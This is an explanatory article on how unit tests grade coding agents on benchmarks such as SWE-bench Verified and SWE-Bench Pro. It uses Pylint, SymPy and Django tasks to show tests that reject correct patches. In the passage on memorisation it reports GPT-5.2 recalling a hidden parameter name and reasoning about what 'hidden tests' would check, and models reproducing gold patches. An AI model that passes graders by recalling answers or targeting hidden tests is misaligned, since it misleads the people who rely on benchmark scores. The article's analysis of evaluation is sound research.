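# Limits of unit tests in grading coding agents when code is new, renamed or restructured

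## Why coding agents are graded by running unit tests

A coding agent is a language model that uses tools to open, search and edit the files in a software project and to run commands until it has a change to submit. Researchers compare agents on benchmarks, which are collections of programming tasks, each with a way to check whether the agent completed it. In the most widely used benchmarks, the check is to run unit tests.

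A unit test is a small program that calls a piece of code and checks the result. For a function that adds one to every number in a list, it can be a single line:

`assert incr_list([1, 2, 3]) == [2, 3, 4]`

The test passes if the function returns `[2, 3, 4]`. If the function returns anything else or crashes, Python raises an error and the test fails. Programmers write tests like this alongside their own code, largely to catch later changes that break something that used to work. Benchmark builders reused these tests to grade solutions that the tests' author never saw. This mostly works for small bug fixes, but it works less well when a task calls for new code, or when an agent picks other names or arranges the code differently, because the author wrote the tests around one particular solution.

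### From comparing text to running code

Until about 2021, researchers mostly graded generated code by comparing its text with a reference answer. They checked for an exact match or used an approximate score, commonly BLEU, which comes from machine translation and counts the short runs of words that two texts share. But correct programs can look different. The function `incr_list` adds 1 to every number in a list, and it can be written as `[i + 1 for i in l]`, `list(map(lambda n: n + 1, l))` or a four-line loop, which have little text in common. `[i - 1 for i in l]` differs from the first version by one character and gives the wrong answer for every non-empty list.

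In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) computed BLEU scores for programs written by Codex, an early OpenAI model for code. The scores of correct and incorrect programs overlapped heavily, so a higher score was poor evidence that a program was correct.

They ran the code instead. They wrote 164 small programming problems by hand, because training data from GitHub could already include solutions to published ones, and called the set HumanEval. Each problem gives the model a function's signature (its name and parameters) and a short description of what the function should do. Unit tests, an average of 7.7 per problem, then check whether the answer is right. With one attempt per problem, the largest Codex model solved 28.8% of them and GPT-3 solved none.

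Running tests takes little effort. Chen and colleagues generated 200 programs for each problem, or 32,800 for a single model. A human reviewer who spent one minute on each would need about 550 hours, and a second reviewer would disagree with some of the verdicts. A computer can test them all without anyone reading the code, and it will return the same verdicts each time, except when a test is unstable. Text comparison is just as easy and repeatable, but tests can also accept a program nobody thought of in advance.

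Chen and colleagues also argued that developers judge code this way. They pointed to test-driven development, in which a team turns the requirements into tests before writing the code. The comparison suits HumanEval fairly well but later benchmarks rather badly, since in test-driven development the tests come first and the programmer can read them.

### How a pull request becomes a task

HumanEval problems are self-contained functions, which are very different from programmers' everyday work. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) takes its tasks from GitHub instead. There, a user opens an issue to report a bug or ask for a feature, a developer responds with a pull request (a proposed set of edits), and the project's maintainers merge the pull request if they accept it. Jimenez and colleagues collected 93,139 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept as candidates the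 11,407 that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue, and that edited the project's test files.

A script then splits each candidate pull request in two. Edits to files with a word like "test" in their path become the test patch, and the rest becomes the gold patch, the human-written change that originally solved the task. The agent gets the code as it stood before the pull request and a specification containing everything it is told about the task, but it never sees the tests. In SWE-bench, the specification is the text of the issue and any comments posted before the developer's first commit.

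The script runs each test twice, once on the old code and once with the gold patch applied, to find out which tests are useful for grading. Tests that fail the first time and pass the second are called fail-to-pass tests, and passing them counts as evidence that a patch solves the problem. Tests that pass both times are called pass-to-pass tests, and they check that a patch does not break existing behaviour. Jimenez and colleagues discarded candidates that had no fail-to-pass tests or would not install, and ended up with 2,294 tasks. The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests.

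The script repeats this procedure to grade an agent's patch. It restores the old code, installs it, applies the test patch and then the agent's patch, and runs the same test files. A patch that still does not apply cleanly after an automatic repair scores zero. A test missing from the log counts as a failure.

*UserSWE* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives the rule in notation, slightly altered here. Let *b* be the base code, *h* the human gold patch and *g* the agent's patch. Then *b + g* is the base code with *g* applied, and *t(s)* is 1 if test *t* passes on code *s* and 0 if it fails.

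- The fail-to-pass set *F* holds every test with *t(b)* = 0 and *t(b + h)* = 1.
- The pass-to-pass set *P* holds every test with *t(b)* = 1 and *t(b + h)* = 1.
- The patch *g* resolves the task when *t(b + g)* = 1 for every test in *F* and every test in *P*.

An agent's resolve rate is the share of tasks it resolves. Claude 2 had the highest resolve rate, 1.96%, of the models that Jimenez and colleagues tested with an ordinary file search in 2023.

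This rule does not use the specification. The gold patch alone determines which tests belong to *F* and *P*, and it is the only solution certain to pass them. Running the tests on the gold patch therefore cannot show whether they match what the issue asks for. A mismatch is likely because a user wrote the issue before anybody had a fix, and a developer who already had the fix wrote the tests, often after a discussion that the agent cannot see.

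The rule is also all-or-nothing, so a patch that passes 51 of 52 tests gets the same score as an empty file. This is sensible if every test checks something the task requires, but harsh if one of them doesn't.

This kind of grading spread quickly. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) calls resolving issues the de facto standard for assessing coding agents.

### Reaching the code, and checking what it does

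A unit test checks both that code can be called and that it behaves correctly. The test has to find a function under a certain name in a certain place and call it with arguments it accepts before it can check the function's behavior. Programmers rarely separate the two checks, because whoever writes the test knows the function's name.

Wu and colleagues describe a case in which a function failed the project's test even though it returned the expected values. The task was to convert a battery's voltage into a percentage, and the test called `estimate_battery_level_percentage(3811)` and checked that it returned 50. One agent had written a function with the same 22 voltage-to-percentage mappings but named it `voltage_to_percent`. The test stopped with an `AttributeError` before comparing any numbers, because the name it called did not exist. When Wu and colleagues ran the same assertions on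 `voltage_to_percent`, all of them passed.

The log of a test run usually shows whether a test failed because it could not find or call the code, or because the code gave a wrong answer. The first kind of failure tends to end in an `ImportError`, an `AttributeError` or a `TypeError`, and the second ends in an `AssertionError`. The grading script records both as a fail. If a test file imports a missing name at the top, Python cannot load the file, so every test in it fails, including those for behaviour the patch did not change.

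HumanEval avoids the problem by giving the model the function's name. The prompt includes `def incr_list(l: list):`, and the tests call `incr_list`. Most bug fixes avoid it too, since the broken function already exists and other code calls it. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), which presents a subset of 500 SWE-bench tasks screened by human annotators, gives an example from the algebra library SymPy. A user reported that `kernS("(2*x)/(x-1)")` crashes. The test calls `kernS` with exactly that text and checks that it returns the right expression, so any real fix passes, however its author wrote it.

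To avoid making agents guess names in SWE-bench, Jimenez and colleagues discarded any task whose tests logged an `ImportError` or an `AttributeError` when run on the old code. These errors probably meant that the tests called something the gold patch had introduced. They reasoned that developers choose such names more or less arbitrarily and seldom put them in the issue, so matching them "may be an impossible task even for human developers". The filter removes new features far more readily than bug fixes, because a new feature usually comes with new functions and its tests usually call them.

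*What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports that 87% of the benchmark's 500 tasks are bug fixes, 9% are feature requests and 4% are refactorings, which change the structure of code while keeping its behaviour. It also cites an analysis by Amazon in which 78% of the changes touch only functions, fewer than two on average. In tasks like these, the tests can nearly always find the code they check. This is partly why SWE-bench had an early reputation for solid grading, but that reputation does not carry over to other kinds of work.

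With a new feature, the agent has to invent names that the original developer also invented. With a new file, it has to invent the location too. With a whole application there may be no existing code for a test to hold on to at all. The odds get worse quickly as the names add up. Suppose the tests for a feature call five new functions, and an agent has a 70% chance of hitting on each name independently. It gets all five right about 17% of the time, however well the functions work. The numbers are made up, but the effect is not: Deng and colleagues call valid solutions with a different interface a common reason for wrongly failing feature and refactoring tasks. (An interface is the set of names, locations, parameters and return types through which other code calls a piece of code.)

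Other details besides a function's name can make a correct patch fail a test. Suppose a specification reads, in full, "Let users export a report as a CSV file, and give a clear error for formats we don't support." Each test line below depends on a detail that this specification leaves open.

| What the test relies on | A line from the test | A correct patch that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Imported name | `from reports import export_report` | Names the function `save_report` |
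| Module path | `from reports.export import export_report` | Puts the function in `reports/writers.py` |
| Parameters | `export_report(report, fmt="csv")` | Names the parameter `file_format` |
| Private helper | `assert _escape_cell('a"b') == '"a""b"'` | Uses Python's own CSV module and needs no helper |
| Replaced (mocked) object | `mock.patch("reports.export.open_file")` | Writes the file with Python's built-in `open` |
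| Exact text or value | `pytest.raises(ValueError, match="Unsupported format: 'xls'")` | Raises a `ValueError` that reads "Cannot export to xls" |

A private helper is a function that a developer writes for internal use, without promising to keep it. A leading underscore in its name marks it as private. A mock is an object that a test substitutes for a real one, for instance to avoid writing to the disk. The test then checks that the code used the mock, so code that does the same work without using it fails.

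The first five rows are about how the code is built. In the last row, the test can run the code but accepts only one of several reasonable results. OpenAI gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user had noticed that one function ignores its `copy` parameter and asked, "Is there anything I am missing?" The developers eventually decided to retire the parameter, so the test passes only if the code gives a deprecation warning with a particular text, down to the version numbers 0.22 and 0.24. The developers settled that text in a discussion the agent cannot see. An agent that makes `copy` work, which is a fair reading of the complaint, fails the test.

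Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, describe a less obvious case from the web framework Django. A date field in a form crashed when a user entered an extremely large year, and the issue asked for the crash to be fixed. The test requires the field to return exactly the string `"0-0-0"`. For other invalid dates, Django returns what the user typed, so a developer could reasonably fix the crash by doing the same here and still fail the test.

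Aggarwal and Hu call a test overspecified when it requires a detail that the specification leaves open. They don't count every missing detail, because then almost every test would be overspecified. Instead, they imagine competent developers who work in the project and have read the specification, but have not seen the tests or the original fix. The test is overspecified if any correct fix these developers might write would fail it. Such developers would use a standard exception type or follow a project-wide pattern without being told, but they would not know to use the string `"0-0-0"`. Cases in between are debatable, and Aggarwal and Hu's two language-model judges, given the same prompt, disagreed on a fair number of tasks.

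### Correct patches that fail, wrong patches that pass

A correct patch can fail the grading tests (a wrong rejection, or false negative), which lowers the agent's score, and an incorrect patch can pass them (a wrong acceptance, or false positive), which raises it. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out.

The first problem researchers noticed was that unit tests can accept incorrect programs. A program can pass a handful of tests even if it works only on the tested inputs. For example, a function that always returns `[2, 3, 4]` passes the test at the start of this section. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) introduced HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with many more tests. Nearly all models had lower pass rates on it, with drops of as much as 28.9% when models were allowed a hundred attempts per problem.

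Tests from real projects have the same weakness. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic-SWE*, examined 17,861 SWE-bench-style tasks, which researchers use to train agents with the test result as the reward. All had passed the usual check that the tests fail on the old code and pass with the gold patch. A language model then wrote plausible but wrong patches, and on 5,351 of the tasks (30%), such a patch passed the tests. A model also judged that those patches were wrong, so the exact share is uncertain, but the passing grades came from running the tests. Liu and colleagues' explanation is that people write these tests to confirm a fix they already have, not to catch other people's mistakes.

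The pass-to-pass tests may also fail to catch a patch that breaks something in a distant part of the project, because SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original pull request edited. Brand and Denain cite researchers who ran whole test suites and found agents' patches that did this.

Adding tests is the obvious way to catch more wrong patches, but it can also reject correct ones. *SWE-ABS* (2026) has a model study a deliberately faulty patch and extend the tests until they reject it while still accepting the gold patch. Aggarwal and Hu report that the stronger tests rejected about 20% of the patches that the original tests had accepted from 30 leading submissions to SWE-bench Verified. A patch has to pass every test, so an added test can only shrink the set of accepted patches. If the new test rejects a correct patch for using different names or return values, checking the test against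 the gold patch will not reveal the mistake, because the gold patch has the names and return values the test expects. Loosening a test, in turn, risks accepting wrong patches.

Rejecting correct patches mattered little when agents failed almost every task. Suppose 5 in every 100 tasks have tests that a correct patch would pass only by luck. Claude 2 failed 98 out of 100 tasks in 2023, so those five would account for about 5% of its failures. For an agent that fails only 15, they would account for a third. Scores are now near that level. OpenAI reports that frontier models went from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months on the public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench.

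Wrong rejections are also harder to prove. One wrong patch that passes shows that a test is too weak, but a patch that fails doesn't by itself show that the test is at fault, as Aggarwal and Hu point out, because the patch may be wrong. Somebody has to judge it against a specification in everyday language, and running more tests does not replace that judgement. So the early evidence came from programmers reviewing tasks one at a time, first for OpenAI's screening in 2024 and later for the audit in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

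## SWE-bench Verified: tests that import a function the task never names

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 SWE-bench tasks that OpenAI released in August 2024, after programmers had screened them for unclear issues and unfair tests. The SWE-bench developers describe the tasks as "solvable given the available information", and AI companies began routinely reporting scores on them when releasing new models. But some of the tasks have tests that reject correct patches, including one from Pylint, a program that checks Python code for mistakes.

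### A helper function for class diagrams

Pylint comes with a second tool, pyreverse, which reads a project and draws a diagram of its classes, listing the attributes of each. The task `pylint-dev__pylint-4551` begins with a user's request, Pylint's *Use Python type hints for UML generation* (UML is a standard notation for such diagrams). The user gave this example:

```python
class C(object):
    def __init__(self, a: str = None):
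        self.a = a
```

The `: str` is a type hint declaring that `a` should be a string. Pyreverse ignored the hint and could not infer the type from the default value, `None`. The user wanted the diagram to show "something like" `a : String`. The rest of the specification was a picture of the current output and some version numbers.

The developer who wrote the gold patch added two functions to `utils.py`. The first, `get_annotation`, takes an assignment such as `self.a = a` and returns its type hint. The second, `infer_node`, returns the hint if there is one and otherwise works out the type as pyreverse did before. According to the merge message, this made the logic reusable and removed some repetition from `inspector.py`. It was a sensible arrangement, but the user hadn't asked for it. Another developer could have read the hints directly in `inspector.py` and produced the same diagram.

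The developer also wrote tests for the new functions, and near the top of the test file is this line:

`from pylint.pyreverse.utils import get_annotation, get_visibility, infer_node`

Of these three functions, only `get_visibility` is old, since a much earlier version of Pylint's test file already imports it. If an agent solves the problem without a function called `get_annotation`, Python stops at the import. OpenAI reproduces the log of such a run, which ends in `ImportError: cannot import name 'get_annotation'`.

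Pylint's file contains 18 test cases, and the error stops all of them:

| Test cases | What they check | New functions they use |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | The diagram files match stored copies | None |
| 4 | `get_visibility` tells public names from private ones | None |
| 10 | `get_annotation` returns the expected type | `get_annotation` |
| 2 | `infer_node` returns the expected set of types | `infer_node`, `get_annotation` |

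The first two cases come closest to testing what the user wanted, since they check the diagrams themselves. They could grade a patch however its code is arranged, but they share a file with tests that depend on that arrangement. As a result, an agent that understands the hints perfectly gets the same `ImportError` as one that submits nothing.

All 18 cases count as fail-to-pass tests, including the four for `get_visibility`, which already worked before the gold patch and has nothing to do with the new feature. The old code has no `get_annotation` either, so the whole test file fails to load on it, and every case fails before the patch and passes after it. If the file had loaded, the four `get_visibility` cases would presumably have been pass-to-pass tests.

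SWE-bench's filter for import errors should have discarded the task because of this failure on the old code, but the task got through anyway.

If an agent guessed the name `get_annotation`, the import would still fail at `infer_node`. Even if it guessed both names, a `get_annotation` that returned the type as plain text would fail with an `AttributeError`, because the tests read the `.name` attribute of the result. The tests also require the label `Optional[str]`, meaning "a string or nothing", for a parameter written `a: str = None`, whereas the user had suggested `String`. `Optional[str]` is arguably the better label, and a commenter on the issue had pointed out that the hint in the example was wrong anyway. But a developer who printed `str`, as written in the code, would also have answered the request.

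Agents can run into a similar problem with names that already exist. When the research organisation Epoch AI runs SWE-bench Verified on new models, its prompt tells them not to modify the tests. Epoch AI explains on its methods page, *SWE-bench Verified*, that without this instruction a model might refactor code in a way that is "conceptually correct, but is graded as a failure", for example by renaming a method or returning a different data structure. A programmer who renames a method normally updates the tests that call it too, but the grading script restores the project's own version of those tests, which uses the old name.

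Epoch AI's instruction probably helps with existing names, because an agent can see which names the existing tests use. It can't help with `get_annotation`, which appears nowhere in the code the agent receives.

### The screening in 2024

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified because it suspected that the original benchmark understated agents' abilities. It recruited 93 developers experienced in Python to review 1,699 tasks chosen at random from SWE-bench's 2,294. The developers first had to pass a test based on 50 tasks that OpenAI's engineers had labelled carefully.

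Three developers separately rated how unclear each task's issue was and whether its fail-to-pass tests would reject valid solutions, each on a scale from 0 to 3. A 2 or 3 on either scale meant the task was unfit for use. OpenAI used the most severe of the three ratings, so a single reviewer could remove a task.

The reviewers flagged 61.1% of the tasks for unfair tests and 38.3% for unclear descriptions. These and a few other problems disqualified 68.3% of the tasks, or about 1,160. The first two shares add up to 99.4%, so at least 31% of the tasks must have been flagged for both. The overlap makes sense, since a vague issue omits more of the details a test might require.

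These figures probably exaggerate the problem. If each reviewer independently flagged one fair task in ten by mistake, 27% of the fair tasks would get at least one flag and be dropped. OpenAI acknowledged that its filter was probably overzealous, and accepted this to have more confidence in the remaining tasks.

Long tasks were much less likely than short ones to pass the screening. Reviewers estimated that 22.2% of the 1,699 tasks, or about 377, would take an experienced engineer an hour or more. OpenAI kept as many of these as it could, but only 45, or about 12%, made it into the final 500, whereas nearly 32% of all tasks passed the screening. OpenAI doesn't break down the reasons for exclusion by task length, so vague descriptions may account for some of the difference. It would also make sense if longer changes introduce more new names and behaviour for tests to depend on.

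GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, resolved 16% of the original SWE-bench with the best agent software OpenAI tried, and 33.2% of SWE-bench Verified, which leaves out the flagged tasks. Scores rose partly because the new set has a larger share of easy tasks. But OpenAI also found higher scores among tasks of similar difficulty, most clearly the easier ones. Removing hard tasks alone would not have had that effect, so the screening must also have removed tasks that were close to impossible.

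The Pylint task passed this screening, so all three of its reviewers must have rated its tests 0 or 1, since one flag was enough to remove a task. They may have missed the import. Reviewers did not necessarily know the projects beforehand, and someone new to pyreverse has no particular reason to notice that two of the three imported functions don't exist yet.

The screening looked sufficient in 2025, when Brand and Denain, writing for Epoch AI, were confident that only 5% to 10% of the 500 tasks (25 to 50) were flawed.

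### The audit in 2026

In the six months before February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI wanted to find out whether the remaining failures came from the models or the benchmark. It had at least six experienced software engineers independently review each of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. Another team checked every problem a reviewer reported.

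The reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. OpenAI divided them into narrow tests, which insist on particular details of how the code is written, wide tests, which check for functionality the specification doesn't mention, and a small remainder. OpenAI gives only percentages of the 138 tasks, but these correspond to whole numbers of tasks, which can then be set against all 500:

| Flaw | Tasks | Share of the 138 audited | Share of all 500 |
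|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow tests | 49 | 35.5% | 9.8% |
| Wide tests | 26 | 18.8% | 5.2% |
| Other | 7 | 5.1% | 1.4% |
| Total | 82 | 59.4% | 16.4% |

OpenAI gives the Pylint task as an example of a narrow test and `sympy__sympy-18199`, which involves no new names, as an example of a wide one. SymPy, the algebra library, has a function `nthroot_mod(a, n, p)` that looks for whole numbers *x* for which *xⁿ* and *a* leave the same remainder when divided by *p*. A user noticed that it misses a solution when *a* is a multiple of *p*. `nthroot_mod(17*17, 5, 17)` should find 0, for example, because 0⁵ and 17 × 17 both leave the remainder 0 when divided by 17. To fix this, a developer only has to check whether *p* divides *a* and, if so, include 0 among the solutions.

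The pull request that fixed this problem also resolved two other issues. According to its description, `nthroot_mod` now "supports composite moduli", which means that *p* no longer has to be prime. This is a much bigger job than fixing the missing zero. If *p* is 15, *n* is 2 and *a* is 4, the usual method is to solve the problem separately for 3 and 5 and then combine the answers, which gives four solutions: 2, 7, 8 and 13. The tests cover all three issues, but the agent receives the text of only one. OpenAI reports that models often fixed the missing zero correctly and then failed the tests for the other two issues.

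The two examples need different fixes. The Pylint specification describes the right feature, and an agent could pass if it were also given the names and return values that the tests rely on. In the SymPy example, the agent already knows the function's name, but it would need the text of the other two issues, or the tests for those issues would have to be removed.

### Why 59.4% is not the rate for the whole benchmark

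OpenAI chose the 138 tasks because o3 had trouble with them. Tests that reject correct patches can cause such trouble, so flawed tasks were bound to be more common in this group than among the other 362.

The percentage also depends on which model is used to select the tasks for audit, even if the benchmark stays the same. Suppose exactly 82 of the benchmark's tasks are flawed, and agents fail all of them. If a weaker model had trouble with 250 tasks, including those 82, auditors would review all 250 and report that 33% were flawed. Selecting the tasks that a perfect programmer fails would leave only the 82, and auditors would report that 100% were flawed.

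News reports and research papers have sometimes misreported the 59.4% figure. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* gives it as the share of "the benchmark's tasks" that are flawed. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) correctly mentions the 138 tasks, but describes them as o3 failures of which 59.4% "were caused by test flaws". The reviewers found flaws in the tasks but did not establish that those flaws caused o3 to fail. o3 may also have written wrong code on some of these tasks, and it may have solved others in some of its 64 attempts. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) is more precise, noting that OpenAI selected the tasks because model performance on them was inconsistent.

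If the reviewers were right about the 82 tasks, at least 16.4% of SWE-bench Verified is flawed, well above the 5% to 10% that Brand and Denain had estimated. The true share could be higher, because nobody audited the other 362 tasks in the same way. A test that o3 reliably passes might still reject a correct patch that uses a less common name. Aggarwal and Hu applied an automatic method to all 500 tasks, and it flagged 23% as having overspecified tests.

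Even 16.4% matters a lot at the top of the leaderboard. An agent that failed these 82 tasks and solved all the others would score 83.6%. The best score at the time of the audit was 80.9%, only 2.7 points lower.

### Passing by remembering the name

OpenAI found that its model GPT-5.2 had nevertheless solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. Those tasks account for 6.2 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, slightly more than the best score had risen in the previous six months.

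One of them, `django__django-14725`, involves the sets of forms that Django can build for editing database records. Its tests use a new parameter, `edit_only`, which lets users change existing records but not add new ones. The specification doesn't say that the parameter must have this name. A developer could just as well call it `allow_new` or `can_create`, and the tests would then fail with a `TypeError`. SWE-bench's filter checked only for import and attribute errors, so it would not have caught a task like this even if it had worked perfectly.

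GPT-5.2 got the name right, and its written reasoning shows that it recalled the name from a later version of Django. It wrote that there is an `edit_only` parameter "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2". Django 4.1 did add the parameter, but the agent was working on code from before that change, so it can't have found the name there. The model also wrote "Hidden tests will check new behavior", so it was at least considering what the grading tests would check.

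A model can know the right name without having memorised the benchmark. `edit_only` is part of Django's public interface, and any programmer who has used a recent version might know it. The Pylint helper, `get_annotation`, is more obscure. Pylint's changelog for version 2.9.0, from June 2021, records only that the developers added type annotations to pyreverse's diagram files, without mentioning the helper. A model that remembers its name has most likely seen the later source code or the tests themselves.

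Passing an overspecified test doesn't prove that a model remembered the missing detail. Aggarwal and Hu point out that an agent may also guess it or infer it from the project. Someone who sees `get_visibility` in `utils.py` could well name a neighbouring function `get_annotation`. For `edit_only`, the model's own reasoning shows that it remembered the detail, but OpenAI doesn't offer the same kind of evidence for the other 30 tasks.

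There is good evidence, though, that models have memorized a lot about these projects. OpenAI used GPT-5 to probe three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, about each task for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced parts of some tasks or their solutions. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini produced the text of the issue and the gold patch, down to the line numbers. Claude reproduced a comment from the changed code word for word. GPT-5 had access to the gold patches and could have leaked details in its questions, so OpenAI used another model to check the most serious cases for leaks. OpenAI published striking examples but not the share of tasks affected.

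Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, tried to measure that share. They showed models the text of each issue piece by piece, without access to the project, and human experts judged whether the answers contained details the models had not yet been shown. For every model, this happened on more than 65% of SWE-bench Verified tasks. In many cases the model knew only which file or function the fix would change, but on more than 18% of the tasks it recalled part of the patch or the tests.

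They then tested how much agents depend on familiar names. A program between the agent and the project replaced the project's own names with invented ones, so Django's `QuerySet` might appear as `LedgerSuite`. It translated the agent's commands back before running them, which left the task itself unchanged. GPT-5.1's resolve rate fell from 44.6% to 37.2%, GPT-5.4-mini's from 46.8% to 40.4% and DeepSeek-v4-Flash's from 72.8% to 66.8%. Rewording the issue, by contrast, made no difference for the two GPT models and lowered DeepSeek-v4-Flash's rate by only two points.

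Strange names could simply make code harder for both people and models to work with. To check, the researchers gave GPT-5.4-mini 110 tasks that were newer than the model, and it resolved 17.27% of them (19 tasks) whether or not the code was disguised. This suggests that the earlier drop on SWE-bench Verified came from lost familiarity, but the evidence is not strong, because a drop of the same proportion here would be only a few tasks.

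Overspecified tests make this kind of memory more useful. When the tests are fair, a model that remembers the project may find the right file sooner, but a model without that memory can still solve the task by reading the code. When the tests depend on an unstated name, reading the code may not be enough. If two agents program equally well, but one knows the missing details for half of the 49 tasks with narrow tests and the other neither knows nor guesses any, their scores will differ by about five percentage points. OpenAI concluded that improvements on SWE-bench Verified increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training.

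Benchmark operators can stop an agent from looking up the human fix. Epoch AI, for example, cuts off network access and deletes the commits made after the issue. These measures don't affect what a model learned in training. *SWE Atlas* (2026) reports that, according to the release notes for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic searched for tasks with signs of memorisation and left them out of its headline scores. This removes credit for remembered names. But if a model fails a task because it doesn't know the name, the task shows no sign of memorisation, so it still counts against the model.

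OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. Five months later, as Aggarwal and Hu note, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks were also broken.

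## SWE-Bench Pro: telling the agent the names the tests expect

Scale AI, which supplies training data and evaluations to AI developers, released SWE-Bench Pro in September 2025. Like SWE-bench, it grades patches with the project's unit tests. But if a test calls a function that doesn't exist yet, the specification is supposed to give the agent the function's name.

SWE-Bench Pro has 1,865 tasks from 41 projects, and 731 of them are public. Deng and colleagues left out trivial edits because they wanted harder tasks than those in SWE-bench Verified, where 161 of the 500 need only one or two changed lines. The average gold patch changes 107 lines in four files. Many of the tasks involve adding new features, and SWE-bench's filter for import errors tended to remove such tasks.

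Scale AI built each task from two consecutive commits (saved states of the project), so some tasks had no proper issue to give the agent. One began with only the commit message "enable vCard v4.0 contact import (close #1328)". A person turned it into a bug report with steps to reproduce the problem and a list of expected behaviour. Much of the specification is therefore new text that Scale AI's writers produced after the code was written, with the gold patch and the tests in front of them.

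### What each field gives away

A specification in SWE-Bench Pro has up to three fields. The problem statement resembles a GitHub issue. The requirements field gives details that the tests check, such as the exact text of a log message. The interface field lists new or changed classes and functions with their file paths, parameters and return values, and is included only for tasks that create or change public interfaces.

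Deng and colleagues print one task in full. It comes from Open Library, an Internet Archive project that aims to have a web page for every book. Its import tool, BookWorm, gets book details from Amazon and a database called ISBNdb, and often finds nothing for books that have only a 13-digit ISBN. According to the problem statement, BookWorm should fall back to Google Books when Amazon returns nothing, convert the result into an Open Library record and save it for import. If Google Books returns no match or several, there should be no result.

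A developer on the project could start work from the problem statement, and the eight requirements settle details it leaves open. For example, BookWorm may turn to Google only if the request contains both `high_priority=true` and `stage_import=true`, and it must log a warning if Google returns more than one book. Other requirements concern the code itself. The tuple `STAGED_SOURCES` in `openlibrary/core/imports.py` must include `"google_books"`, and a function named `stage_from_google_books` must save its result with `Batch.add_items`. Deng and colleagues say that requirements never include specific code, but the requirement for `stage_from_google_books` comes close, since it names the function to write, the file to put it in and the existing method to call.

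The interface has eight entries, all in `scripts/affiliate_server.py`. Four are functions:

| Function | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| `fetch_google_book` | A 13-digit ISBN | Google's raw answer, or `None` if the request fails |
| `process_google_book` | Google's raw answer | An Open Library record, or `None` |
| `stage_from_google_books` | An ISBN of either length | `True` if it saved a record, otherwise `False` |
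| `get_current_batch` | A name such as `"amz"` or `"google"` | The batch of records waiting for import |

With this list, a test can pass a stored Google response to `process_google_book` and check the returned record. The return values matter as much as the names because, without the list, a developer might raise an exception or return an empty record for an unusable response, and a test that expects `None` would fail.

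The other four entries are two classes, `BaseLookupWorker` and `AmazonLookupWorker`, and a `run` method for each. They split the work of looking up books into a general class and one for Amazon that handles up to ten books at a time. An agent could add Google Books without either class, though the split may be good design.

An interface like this would have solved the import problem in the Pylint task, where the tests import `get_annotation` and `infer_node`. The agent would also have needed a requirement specifying the label `Optional[str]`.

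The interface list is incomplete even in the printed example. One requirement is that a script must use `stage_bookworm_metadata`, but the list has no entry for that function. If the function is new, the agent has its name but must choose its location and parameters.

### What happens without the extra fields

To see how much the extra fields matter, Deng and colleagues ran two models with the problem statement alone:

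| Model | All fields | Problem statement only | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high reasoning effort) | 25.9% | 8.4% | 17.5 points |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7% | 8.2% | 14.5 points |

Both models solved about two thirds fewer tasks. Deng and colleagues attribute this to the tests rejecting correct solutions, because agents with more freedom submit more varied solutions and the tests accept only a narrow range of them.

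That is surely part of the explanation, but removing the fields also removes information about what the software should do. Suppose the tests check everything the fields specify in the Google Books task. An agent that sees only the problem statement could then fail in quite different ways:

| What the agent no longer knows | What it might do | Is the failure a wrong rejection? |
|---|---|---|
| The name `process_google_book` | Write an equivalent function called `parse_google_result` | Yes |
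| Google is a fallback only for requests with both settings | Ask Google whenever Amazon finds nothing | Yes by the problem statement, but the project wanted something else |
| New entries in `source_records` must not replace old ones | Overwrite the record of where the data came from | Probably not, since a careful developer would have kept it |

Deng and colleagues say that agents should be able to solve each task from the problem statement alone. If so, every additional failure would be the tests' fault. But the Google Books problem statement doesn't mention `high_priority=true`, which the requirements demand, so their claim doesn't hold for the exact behaviour required in this task.

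The experiment's budget could also have affected the result. Each attempt was limited to 50 turns and $2, and an agent that doesn't know which file to edit uses more of both searching for it. Even with all the fields available, GPT-5 struggled under these limits. It never submitted a patch in 394 of the 541 failed attempts that Deng and colleagues analysed, so the tests can't have wrongly rejected its work in those cases.

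Other experiments give some idea of how much the missing names matter. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) took 381 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro and cut down their problem statements to resemble the short requests that people type to coding agents. The cuts included the desired behaviour, the reason for a feature and the steps to reproduce a bug, but names and signatures were not among the categories removed. The resolve rates of seven models fell by an average of 6.4 points overall and 3.7 points on feature requests.

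These drops are much smaller than 14.5 or 17.5 points, which suggests that the names and other exact details account for much of the difference in Deng and colleagues' experiment. The comparison is loose, though, because the models were different and shortening a problem statement is not the same as deleting a list of requirements written to match the tests.

*FeatureBench* (2026), a benchmark of new features, comes closer to isolating the effect. It removed only the function signatures and the paths for calling them, and success rates fell markedly.

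So Deng and colleagues are probably right about the main cause, but their experiment can't show how many of the lost successes were correct patches. To find out, someone would have to rename the functions in the failed patches to match the tests and run the tests again, as Wu and colleagues did with the battery function, or read the patches and judge whether they are correct.

### Design becomes part of the question

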